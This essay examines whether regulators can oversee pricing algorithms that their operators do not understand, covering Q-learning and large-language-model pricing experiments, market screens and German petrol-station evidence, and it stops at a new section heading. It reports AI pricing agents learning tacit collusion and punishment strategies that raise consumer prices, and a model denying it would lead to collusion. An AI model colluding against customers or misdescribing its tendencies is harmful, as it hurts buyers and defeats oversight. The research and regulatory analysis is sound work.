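# Can regulators oversee algorithmic strategies that the companies running them do not understand?

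## What it means to run a system whose strategy you do not know

A learning system is software that improves through trial and feedback instead of following steps a programmer wrote. Companies use such systems to set prices, trade securities, rank posts and, more recently, carry out whole tasks as agents. People choose a system's goal and general design, but its specific behavior comes from training. A company can therefore run a system every day and profit from it without being able to tell regulators what the system would do if circumstances changed.

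In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019), the economist Joseph Harrington imagines two online booksellers with the same titles. A manager at each one, unhappy with the margins, installs pricing software without knowing that the other has done the same. Neither manager understands how the software works or can predict what prices it will set. Profits dip a little at first, but then prices and profits rise together, and both managers keep the software.

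In Harrington's account, such software has two parts. A pricing rule assigns a price to each situation the software can distinguish, and a learning algorithm revises the rule based on the profits it brings. Managers choose only the broad type of software and its objective, the number that training tries to increase (here, profit over time). Neither choice directly sets the prices that the software eventually charges. Harrington thinks it fair to assume that no employee could predict those prices, or perhaps even explain them afterwards.

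The operator is the company that uses a learning system, whether or not it built the system. A bookseller that rents pricing software from a vendor, for example, is the operator. A learned strategy is a rule that the system acquired by training and that nobody wrote down. It determines how the system acts in each situation, including situations that have not yet occurred. In a 2020 simulation, for instance, two pricing programs learned to punish each other's price cuts. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out that nobody had coded such a scheme or supplied it as an input.

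### Why a complete log does not reveal the strategy

Much of the difficulty lies in the words "situations that have not yet occurred", as a small game from Harrington's article illustrates. Two sellers each charge a high or a low price. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If both charge the high price, each earns 4. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. The low price is the competitive one, because a seller whose rival charges it would earn 1 instead of 2 by charging the high price.

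Suppose that the software sets its price using only the two prices from the previous period. There are then four possible situations, and a strategy is a list of four prices, one for each situation. Suppose also that, according to the records, both sellers have charged the high price every day for three years. The software has then used only one entry on its list during that time. The table compares three rules that Harrington describes with a simpler one, which is to always charge the high price.

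| Rule | Both were high | Own high, rival low | Own low, rival high | Both were low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | High | High | High | High |
| Tit-for-tat | High | Low | High | Low |
| One-period punishment | High | Low | Low | High |
| Grim punishment | High | Low | Low | Low |

Of the sixteen possible lists, eight prescribe the high price after two high prices. Any pair of those eight produces the same log if both sellers start high, but the rules affect competition very differently. A seller whose rival is "always high" can undercut it and earn 6 instead of 4 in every period, so high prices last only until a seller tries this. Against grim punishment, the same cut earns an extra 2 once and then costs 2 in every later period. With these payoffs, one-period punishment exactly cancels the gain from the cut, so it barely deters even a seller that values tomorrow's profit as highly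 as today's.

An investigator with a perfect log of this market would know every price but not whether a threat was sustaining them. A threat that works is never triggered, so the log doesn't record it. Learning systems occasionally try other prices, which reveals some of the other entries. But they do this less as training goes on, so the log is most informative about the period when the rule was still changing. Real pricing software may also track costs, stock, the day of the week and several rivals at once, and its log will then cover far fewer than one in four of the possible situations.

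### From Wiener's checkers machine to pricing software

The worry is much older than online retail. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued against the view that a machine can only give back what people have put into it. His counterexample was checkers programs of the kind IBM had built. Such a program scored each possible move by weighting a few factors. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games and adopted the weights that best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

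Wiener granted that people may eventually come to understand any machine they build, but he argued that a machine that works faster than its owner can think may finish the job, and do the damage, before anyone understands how it was doing it. Automation tends to "remove from the mind of the designer and operator an effective understanding" of how the machine reaches its conclusions and what its tactics are for. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch would not have saved him, because he did not know in time that he needed to use it. Wiener compared him to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are.

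The booksellers are less likely than the bottle maker to notice a problem, because high book prices hurt customers but enrich the operator, so the two managers see only good results. Unsalable bottles hurt the owner, who will sooner or later see the loss in the accounts.

Pricing software turned Wiener's general warning into a legal question. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to around 2015. That year, the US Department of Justice charged sellers of posters on Amazon Marketplace who had agreed on prices and then written code to carry out the agreement. Those sellers knew the strategy because it was their own. *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, a working paper by Ezrachi and Stucke from the same year, places such cases at the easy end of a scale. At the hard end is the "Autonomous Machine", where competitors separately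 install self-learning software and give it a target such as profit, and the software works out how to reach it. For that case, the paper's summary table lists no evidence of agreement or intent and describes liability as "Unclear".

It is unclear how common the hard case is. Harrington assumed for the sake of his legal argument that learning systems can collude, but was openly skeptical of anyone who claimed to know that they would in real markets. Simulations have multiplied since then, but Wu and Zeevi still call the empirical evidence sparse. It is easier to document that operators do not fully understand their systems than to document the harm.

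### Three sources of ignorance

One reason a company may not know its system's strategy is complexity. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks a customer's card when she buys a washing machine in a town she has never visited. The bank's staff can inspect every number in the model, but nobody can turn those numbers into a description of which purchases the filter stops. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the firms using AI reported some method of explaining their models. The two most popular methods estimate how much each input contributed to the model's predictions. Such an estimate may well settle the customer's complaint, but it falls far short of describing what the filter will do when spending habits change.

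Knowledge of a strategy can also be divided among several people. Suppose a hotel rents its pricing software. The vendor's engineers know the model but have never heard of the town's annual festival, the hotel's revenue manager knows the festival but not the model, and the finance director who set the profit target knows neither. Each could answer part of a regulator's question. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they use, while 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributed this largely to the use of third-party models. Third-party products made up a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. Accountability was also divided, with 72% of firms assigning it to executives, 64% to developers and data scientists, and 57% to business units. Most firms named three or more responsible people or bodies.

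These answers are self-assessments, and the question was about technologies in general, so they are only a rough guide to how many firms could say what their systems would do. They are also two years old. Firms could respond to a new edition of the survey until 31 July 2026, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026).

Some strategies appear only when systems interact, so the remaining source does not require a complicated model. Two secondhand booksellers, for example, might each have one copy of the same book. One always prices 25% above the other, and the other always prices 1% below the first. Each rule is simple and has a sensible reason behind it. Together they raise the price by almost 24% a round, and after 48 rounds a $40 book costs more than a million dollars. Neither owner could have found the spiral by reading his own rule. Ezrachi and Stucke mention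 a real case in which automatic pricing on Amazon raised the price of the biology book *The Making of a Fly* to $23,698,655.93.

Learning makes this harder to foresee, because each system adapts to a rival that is also changing. Harrington notes that such a pair may never settle, and that where it does settle is not fixed in advance. Wu and Zeevi show three runs of one simulated market with the same two learning sellers, in which only chance differed. Prices ended near the competitive level in one run, near the collusive level in another, and near neither in the third. Their main result is more reassuring: prices converge to the competitive level if the sellers keep experimenting enough, or if they take each other's prices into account when they estimate demand. Inspecting one program at a time can mislead even when the inspector understands it. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms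 Can Drive Up Prices* recounts a proof by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and three other computer scientists that two programs, each of which looks harmless on its own, can together keep prices high even though one never reacts to the other.

### The four tasks of an overseer

An overseer, whether a competition authority, a financial regulator or a court, has to detect a harmful strategy, prove what it is, decide who is responsible for it, and correct it. The operator's ignorance of the strategy makes all four tasks harder, though not equally.

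Investigators usually detect a cartel when a member confesses or somebody finds the emails, but Harrington's two managers have nothing to confess. Investigators can still use market data, because prices far above costs look the same whether a conspiracy or a training run produced them, but it is hard to know which pattern to look for. In the simulations of *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), prices rose among agents that had no means of retaliating, so a test that looked only for punishment would have missed the rise. A check for price changes that would have been profitable flagged most of those cases. This after-the-fact analysis of one simulated market is weak evidence about real markets, but it is a reason not to search for only one pattern.

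A program's strategy may even be easier to prove than a human manager's. The manager's strategy is in the manager's head, and no court can replay last year with a different rival to see what the manager would have done. When software sets the price, the firm's strategy is, as Harrington puts it, "in principle, observable". An investigator can feed the program a situation that never arose, such as a sudden price cut by the rival, and see what price it sets. That fills in the blank entries of the four-part list, even if the operator does not understand the program. In practice this is harder. Harrington concedes that reading the code will not reveal the pricing rule of the most relevant learning algorithms, so the investigator has to test them. Testing requires the version that was running at the time, and a system that has kept learning may no longer contain it. When there are many more situations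 than four, the investigator also has to guess which ones are worth testing.

Ignorance helps the operator most when courts decide who is responsible. Courts ask what people intended and whom they agreed with, and an operator can truthfully reply that it intended only to make money and agreed with nobody. Wu and Zeevi observe that opaque software gives sellers "plausible deniability". This creates a bad incentive, because a company that studies its own system may learn things that count against it, while one that never looks keeps its defense. But this obstacle comes from the legal rule, which legislators can change without understanding the models. US courts already hold companies criminally responsible for employees who break antitrust law against express instructions. Whether the same reasoning applies to software is disputed.

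Correcting a firm's pricing was awkward long before learning systems. In 1988 Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors were likely to react. With a learning system, the operator may not know what to change either. Nobody wrote the strategy into the code, so there is no line to delete, and if the operator retrains the system toward the same objective in the same market, the old strategy may come back. An authority that doesn't understand the strategy can still order the operator to switch the system off, give it a different objective or keep prices under a ceiling. But these measures are crude. A bookseller that switches off its software to comply also loses whatever part of it was matching stock to demand.

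## How pricing systems learn strategies that nobody wrote

Most of what researchers know about learned pricing strategies comes from studying Q-learning, a method Watkins set out in a 1989 Cambridge thesis. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it in the experiment that most later work repeats, extends or disputes. Q-learning is slow and rather crude, but an outsider can follow every step, so it is useful for studying how a system learns a strategy that nobody wrote.

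### How Q-learning fills in a table

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The state is the information the program has before it acts, usually the prices that the sellers charged in the previous period. The action is the price it charges next. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state and pricing as well as possible afterwards. Later profit counts for a little less, so with a discount factor δ of 0.95, a dollar of profit in the next period is worth 95 cents now.

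The cells start with arbitrary numbers. In each period the program finds the row for the current state, charges the price with the highest number and collects a reward, which here is the period's profit. It then sees what its rival charged, which gives it the next state, and revises the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next state's row)

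The learning rate, which Calvano and colleagues write as α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

Suppose two sellers have both been charging 1.78 and each earns 0.323 a period. The cell for staying at 1.78 holds 6.46, which is what earning 0.323 a period forever is worth. The cell for cutting the price to 1.62 holds 6.50, so the program cuts and earns 0.355. But the highest value in the row for the new state is only 6.00, because the rival charged low prices on earlier visits to that state. With α at 0.15, the cell for the price cut becomes 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.00), or 6.43. This is less than 6.46, so the next time both prices are 1.78, the program will keep its price at 1.78, even though it has no concept of a rival or a threat.

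The program sometimes charges a random price, because if it always charged the price with the highest estimated value, it would never test its estimates for the others. In the 2020 experiment, the chance of a random price in period t was e^(−βt), which starts at 100% and shrinks toward zero. With β at 0.000004, the setting the paper examines most closely, about two in three prices are still random after 100,000 periods, but only about one in fifty after a million.

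A single Q-learning program in a stable environment will find the best rule if it explores enough. Two programs that keep adapting to each other are not guaranteed to, so researchers have to run them to see what rules they settle on.

### A market with two sellers

The market in the experiment is small enough to work out by hand. Each seller has a product of quality 2 that costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of customers is:

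q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The 0.25 sets how sensitive customers are to price, and a smaller number would make them quicker to switch to the cheaper seller. Profit is the margin times the share, (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The table gives the results for three pairs of prices.

| Prices | Seller 1's share | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Customers who buy nothing |
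|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 47% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 36% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 27% |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 62% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 16% |

At 1.47, the competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. At 1.92, the monopoly price, their combined profit is highest, but each is tempted to undercut. The most profitable cut, to about 1.66, raises the cutter's profit from 0.34 to 0.41 for one period. If both sellers then charge 1.47 for one period before returning to 1.92, the cutter loses about 0.11, roughly one and a half times the 0.07 it gained. In Harrington's two-price game, one period of punishment exactly cancelled the gain. Sellers can therefore keep prices at the monopoly level by briefly punishing any cut and then returning to 1.92, provided both follow this rule and care about the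 next period.

To compare markets, Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level toward the monopoly level:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

When both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 and the index is 0.87. The price is only 68% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. The index is higher because profits rise steeply at first and level off near the monopoly price. Some later papers calculate the index from prices, which gives lower numbers for the same market. At 1.78, customers pay about 21% more than they would under competition.

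### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues let each program choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. With two sellers and a memory of one period, each program's table had 225 states and 3,375 cells. The programs could not communicate, and they began with no knowledge of demand. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods. For a combination in the middle of the range, this took 850,000 periods on average.

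The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, and 0.85 for the one studied in detail. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Differences between the sellers mattered less than economists usually expect. When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, the index was still 0.71. A rival that entered and left the market at random had a larger effect, lowering the index to below 0.60.

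High prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn. One check was to remove the conditions that a punishment strategy needs. Programs without memory could not punish, and their index was only slightly above what the coarse price list alone would produce. When a dollar in the next period was worth only 35 cents, the index dropped to 0.16.

Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and left the other alone. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, a forced cut to the price that would earn the most in that one period did not raise the cutter's discounted profit, and on average it lowered that profit by 3% to 4%. After a small cut, both programs went lower still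 before recovering, which would be unlikely if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level.

The researchers also acknowledge that they could not fully describe the learned strategies, even though they had both tables and knew what each program would do in every state. A strategy here assigns one of 15 prices to each of 225 states, so the number of possible strategies has 265 digits, whereas Harrington's two-price game has only sixteen strategies. When the researchers averaged over sessions that ended at the same prices, they found no recognizable pattern apart from high prices in that state and lower ones elsewhere. Each pair of programs had reached its own arrangement through its own history. The researchers resorted to forcing a price cut to see how the programs responded, because they could answer that question. An operator with the same table would be no better able to describe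 its program's strategy.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared Q-learning programs with human volunteers in the same market, where 60 simulated customers bought from the cheapest seller. Two programs kept prices higher than two people did. One program against one person produced prices much like those of two people, and in markets with three sellers, a single program made competition stronger. The most successful programs learned "win-stay lose-shift", which means repeating a price that worked and changing one that did not. With only two prices, this is the one-period punishment rule from Harrington's game, and again nobody had programmed it.

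### Slow training and the choice of algorithm

Training time is the obvious practical problem. If sellers changed prices every five minutes, 850,000 periods would take about eight years. Q-learning needs so many periods because it corrects only one cell of its table at a time, and the table grows quickly as sellers are added, from 3,375 cells with two sellers to more than 750,000 with four.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm can train its software in a simulation, where a session takes seconds. But simulation helps only partly, because each program learns to coordinate with a particular partner. When the researchers matched trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time, but that is still tens of thousands of periods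 at real prices. At five minutes each, 30,000 periods would take more than three months, and the firm would earn less than it could during that time. The delay would matter much less in trading, where millions of periods can pass within days.

Firms use methods of this kind. Werner cites Alibaba researchers who reported that a form of Q-learning outperformed the company's earlier pricing methods. Werner also cites a survey of pricing tools for sellers on platforms such as Amazon, in which 27% of the tools were self-learning according to their vendors. The vendors' claims do not show which algorithm the tools use.

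The choice of algorithm matters a great deal. A simpler pricing program considers only today's profit and stores one profit estimate for each price. It once tried 1.62 when its rival charged 1.47, and earned 0.21. Now both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 each. Cutting the price to 1.62 would earn 0.355 today, but the program's estimate for that price is still 0.21. The program won't correct the estimate unless it tries 1.62 again, so this one outdated number keeps prices high without any threat of retaliation.

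*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) examined how a pricing program's design affects prices. In one design, the program updates its estimate for every possible price after each period, using what that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. Switching to this design brought short-sighted sellers' prices down to the competitive level, according to the summary in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026). Prices had been high because the program never evaluated some alternatives.

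Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disagreement comes from how the programs explore. A program can be made to explore by starting every cell at a number that is much too high. Each price it tries then earns less than the number in its cell, so the program lowers that number and tries another price. Exploration ends when the numbers have come down. The researchers accept that high prices that arise this way may well be spurious, but they argue that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

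Even if they are right, an engineer might choose either method for reasons unrelated to competition, and would have no particular reason to expect the choice to affect what customers pay. Wu and Zeevi's model offers some reassurance, because taking rivals' prices into account leads to competitive prices and is also more profitable for each seller. Firms that choose software by its profits might then gradually adopt the safer design. But the model assumes simple linear demand and one particular way of estimating it.

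### A strategy or a mistake?

Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reviewed this literature from a computer science perspective and thought that economists and lawyers were overestimating what learning software could do. Researchers can use simple algorithms in simple simulated markets, so they avoid the difficulties that practitioners face in real markets. Dorner concluded that it was probably too early to adapt antitrust law to self-learning software, but that software that sets prices centrally for several competitors might already justify legislation.

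The review also offers a way to tell punishment from ordinary competition. Even in competitive markets, sellers tend to follow a rival's price cut to keep their customers, so retaliation is good evidence of collusion only if the retaliator gives up short-run profit by doing it. By this standard, the evidence from the 2020 experiment looks weaker than it first appears. In the game above, a seller that expects its rival to stay at 1.62 earns most by charging about 1.54, and the programs dropped to that price. They also dropped to about 1.54 after the smallest possible cut. That was below the price that would have earned them the most in the short run, but the difference was less than 1% of one period's profit.

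Dorner allows for other signs, such as a seller passing up an obvious short-term gain. The programs do this, since cutting the price from 1.78 to 1.62 would raise short-term profit. But the seller with the stale entry also does it, by mistake.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated how much the best possible deviation would earn. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, stopped the learning, and searched for the most profitable way to play against each program. The one-period price cut from the original experiment was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, similar to the earlier result, but the best deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average. They also found, as Epivent and Lambin had earlier, that a program usually responds to a rival's price *increase* by cutting its own price, which would be odd behavior in a cartel. They think the high prices last because neither program ever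 tries the profitable deviation.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions each program played a best response to the other, and that on average a program missed out on only 0.2% of the profit it could have earned. In the newer study, at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs. The training differed. The newer study stopped after two million periods and restarted the market every 10,000, while the original let the programs run until they were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also describe the earlier losses as one-step losses, whereas their own figure includes the effect of the rival's later reactions. One or both of these differences may explain the conflicting results, but for now the claim that Q-learning programs deter each other is less secure than the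 claim that they charge high prices.

Q-learning can produce a real threat. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which sellers using Q-learning adopt grim punishment, which means they respond to any price cut by returning to the competitive price forever, and under which carrying out that threat is in each seller's own interest. The programs in the 2020 experiment never learned that rule. They tried prices at random so often that, under it, one would soon have cut its price by accident and left both stuck at the competitive price.

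Customers pay the same high price whatever the cause, but the cause determines whether better software would help, as Calvano and colleagues explained in an early version of their paper. Better software should solve the problem if prices are high because the current software is not sophisticated enough, but it will make the problem worse if the software has learned to collude.

### Agents that arrive already trained

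Large language models are far more capable than a table of 3,375 numbers, and a company can use one without training it first. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the same market as the Q-learning experiment, but had a separate copy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set each seller's price. In every period the model received a goal in plain language, its production cost, the last 100 periods of prices, and its own sales and profits. It also received notes it had written to itself in the previous period. The researchers did not tell the model the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer, and the two copies could affect each other only through prices. Each run lasted 300 periods.

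Both sets of instructions in the main experiment made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore different strategies. They differed in a sentence or two. The first version added that the model should not take actions that undermine profitability. The second suggested considering risky or aggressive options and noted that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, over 21 runs of each. But they were much higher with the first version, where total profits came close to the monopoly level and some prices exceeded it.

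Asker and his co-authors had found that telling Q-learning programs that lower prices increase sales can change the outcome considerably, so Fish and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference in prices between the two texts. It did not, because models given the profit reminder already gave the right answer when asked how lower prices affect sales. A manager comparing the two texts would have had little reason to expect one to lead to higher prices than the other.

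The researchers looked for reasons for the prices in the plans the models had written down. Some plans included warnings against starting a price war, and these were more common under the instructions that led to higher prices. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to an early period in a finished run, replaced the model's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set prices again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly levels. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The notes therefore influence prices, but the warnings about price wars cannot fully explain the higher prices. Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, and the experiment erased the model's other notes along with the old plan.

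The models also followed each other's prices, though weakly. With the profit reminder, when one seller's price was 0.10 lower, the other's was about 0.01 lower in the next period. With the other instructions, the response was about a fifth of that. These figures come from ordinary price fluctuations, so they are little help in predicting how a model would respond to a large, sudden cut. Still, the responses are small compared with the drop from 1.78 to 1.54 among the Q-learning programs, and the models may have been avoiding a price war that their rivals would not have joined.

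In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable successor to GPT-4, and also when demand is noisy or the sellers' products differ. A careful merchant could not have discovered the problem by asking the model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises the same question about agents that developers train further in the market itself.

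### More sellers and different software

Coordination is relatively easy when two sellers use copies of the same model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied what happens when there are more sellers or the sellers are less alike. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximize profit over a longer or shorter period. Before the main tests, they confirmed that agents came within 5% of the theoretical price in one-period markets, with and without a competitor. The table shows how far above the competitive level prices ended.

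| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data and one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
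| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |

The jump to 36% with three sellers is surprising because economists expect more sellers to mean lower prices. Part of the jump may come from measuring prices as a percentage above the competitive level. Adding a third seller to the earlier two-seller game would lower the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.37 and raise the monopoly price from 1.92 to 2.00. Perfect collusion would then put prices 46% above the competitive level instead of 31%, so the same degree of coordination would produce a larger percentage. Three agents took longer to coordinate than two, and five had not coordinated by the time the experiment ended.

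Differences between pricing agents usually helped customers by making it harder for the agents to keep prices high together. An agent with less data cannot easily detect a rival's price cut, so it cannot reliably punish one, and a short-sighted agent gives later profits too little weight to cooperate dependably. Q-learning programs paired with language models failed to coordinate within 1,000 periods. Differences in model size did not help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Regulators who only counted the different models in a market would have missed this.

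Keppo and colleagues do not claim to know how their agents coordinate, and they point out that the firms using such models have no more insight than researchers do. They argue that an authority can still measure prices, which are what hurt consumers. Their results also imply that a hotel renting a pricing agent would need to know what its competitor has installed, because prices may be 22% or 2% above the competitive level depending on that choice. Competitors do not normally tell each other this.

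## Looking for harmful strategies in market data

A hotel usually cannot find out which pricing agent a competitor uses, and a competition authority doesn't know at first either, but both can look up the competitor's room rates. An authority can use public prices or bids alone to run a screen, which is a statistical search for patterns that warrant an investigation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that detection is likely to be easier for an authority that also has the sellers' code, training data and full price histories. But no authority can collect all that from every company, so it needs an easy way to decide which companies to ask.

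### From public prices to an open case

Suppose an authority wants to check 1,000 small towns for petrol stations that have stopped competing. It first needs a benchmark, an estimate of what prices would be under competition, which could come from similar towns, the same town in earlier years, or a model of demand. It then removes price differences that have an innocent explanation. For example, pump prices will rise if the wholesale price rises by 5 cents, and a station near a beach will charge more in August. Finally, it tests whether the remaining difference is too large or too regular to be chance. If so, it opens a case and asks the stations for documents and records.

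The hardest part is finding a benchmark, because an authority looking for learned collusion has no known cartel collapse to study. *The Effect of Explicit Communication on Pricing* (Clark and Houde, 2014) had an unusually good benchmark because an investigation by Canada's Competition Bureau had already broken up a petrol cartel in Québec. The paper follows prices as the cartel collapsed and compares its towns with others in the province that had previously charged similar prices. Collusion was associated with high margins and with prices that rose in a different way from how they fell.

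The authority could instead calculate the benchmark. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes simulating the prices that learning programs would charge when competing and when colluding, then using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check which set the real prices resemble. The test measures the largest gap between two distributions. This approach takes few resources, but the simulation has to resemble the real market, and the authority doesn't know what software the sellers use.

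Even with a perfect benchmark, high prices do not prove collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that prices can rise above the usual competitive level because one seller's software is faster. If a shop knows that its rival will match any price cut within minutes, it has little reason to cut. Customers then pay more, even though neither shop is punishing the other or giving up profit to keep prices high.

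Screens also produce many false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose that stations collude in 10 of the 1,000 towns, and that the screen catches 8 of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag about 58 towns, and in about 50 of them the stations will be innocent. When algorithms learn to collude, there are no incriminating emails, so investigators will need a different kind of evidence to tell the 8 colluding towns from the 50 innocent ones.

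### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines them around the time pricing software became widely available there. Since August 2013, stations have had to report price changes in real time to a government unit, which shares them with apps and navigation systems. Germany introduced this rule because regulators were worried about tacit collusion, but Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, note in a summary of it that such rules also let pricing software monitor rivals perfectly.

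The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they had to infer it from prices. Suppose a station used to change its price four times a day and took three hours to follow a rival. From one week in June 2017, it changes its price ten times a day and follows within twenty minutes. Something has clearly changed, and software is a likely explanation. The researchers looked for sudden changes of this kind in four measures:

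- how often a station changed its price each day
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

They found the week with the sharpest break in each measure, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this standard, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were advertising the software. The method can misclassify stations, since a keen new manager might cause similar breaks. In an earlier draft that used three measures, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) had counted about 30% of stations as adopters.

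Simply comparing adopters with other stations would also be misleading. A station might install the software because it has a good manager, who would have raised profits anyway. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand may pay part of the cost or train the staff, for reasons that have little to do with any one station's manager. This method works as long as the brands that promoted the software did not simultaneously make other changes that affected margins.

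A margin here is the pump price minus the wholesale price. The table combines the findings in the published abstract with the effect sizes that Clark and Ershov give for the then-forthcoming version.

| Stations | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Average effect of adoption | up roughly 15% |
| Monopoly: the only station in its local market | no increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | no increase |
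| Two or three stations, all adopt | up almost 40%, compared with markets where none adopted |

Other figures still circulate because the estimates changed between drafts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), for example, cites the 2020 draft for increases of 28% in markets with two stations and 9% in all markets with competitors, and leaves out the condition that both stations must adopt. These percentages refer to margins, which are a small part of the price. In the 2021 draft, an increase of 38% came to 3.2 cents a litre.

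The comparison with monopoly stations is the most informative part of the study. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. Margins rose only where stations had rivals, and in small markets only where every station had adopted the software, so it probably weakened competition.

It is less clear how the software raised margins. After all the stations in a market had adopted it, each became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The software could have learned to punish price cuts, but as Dorner pointed out about the simulations, competing sellers also follow price cuts to keep their customers. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which would fit software that learns slowly. But the draft's price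 data ended in December 2018, so they covered only a few months of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017.

Shared software could also explain part of the increase. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted a program from one vendor, a2i Systems. If two neighboring stations rent the same program, the vendor may be coordinating their prices, intentionally or not, and coordination need not have emerged between independent systems. The researchers could not see which program a station used. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether margins rise when competitors use the same program, different ones, or both.

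The study also reports an average over many markets. An authority could use it to justify investigating petrol stations, but it doesn't identify any pair of stations that colluded. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the brands or software companies.

### Price wars and resets in online retail

Pricing software can also lower prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff (2025) studied online sellers who started using repricing tools, which change a seller's price automatically when competitors change theirs. The adopters' prices fell by 16.9% and market prices fell by 9.7%, so an authority that compared prices before and after adoption would have had no reason to worry.

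Sellers who keep undercutting each other soon have little profit left, so companies that make pricing tools added a "resetting" strategy. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle and undercut each other by a few cents at a time until the price reaches $30. One shop's program then raises its price to $40. The other shop has no reason to stay at $30, so it moves up to just under $40, and the undercutting starts again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted such a strategy.

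Resetting was still relatively rare in the data. According to Musolff's model, it could become much more common if the available tools stay the same, and the average price over a cycle would then equal the monopoly price. People designed this strategy, so a regulator could ask the vendor to explain it. But a screen that treats frequent undercutting as a sign of healthy competition would miss it in the kettle market, where most price changes are cuts.

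### Bidders that look competitive one at a time

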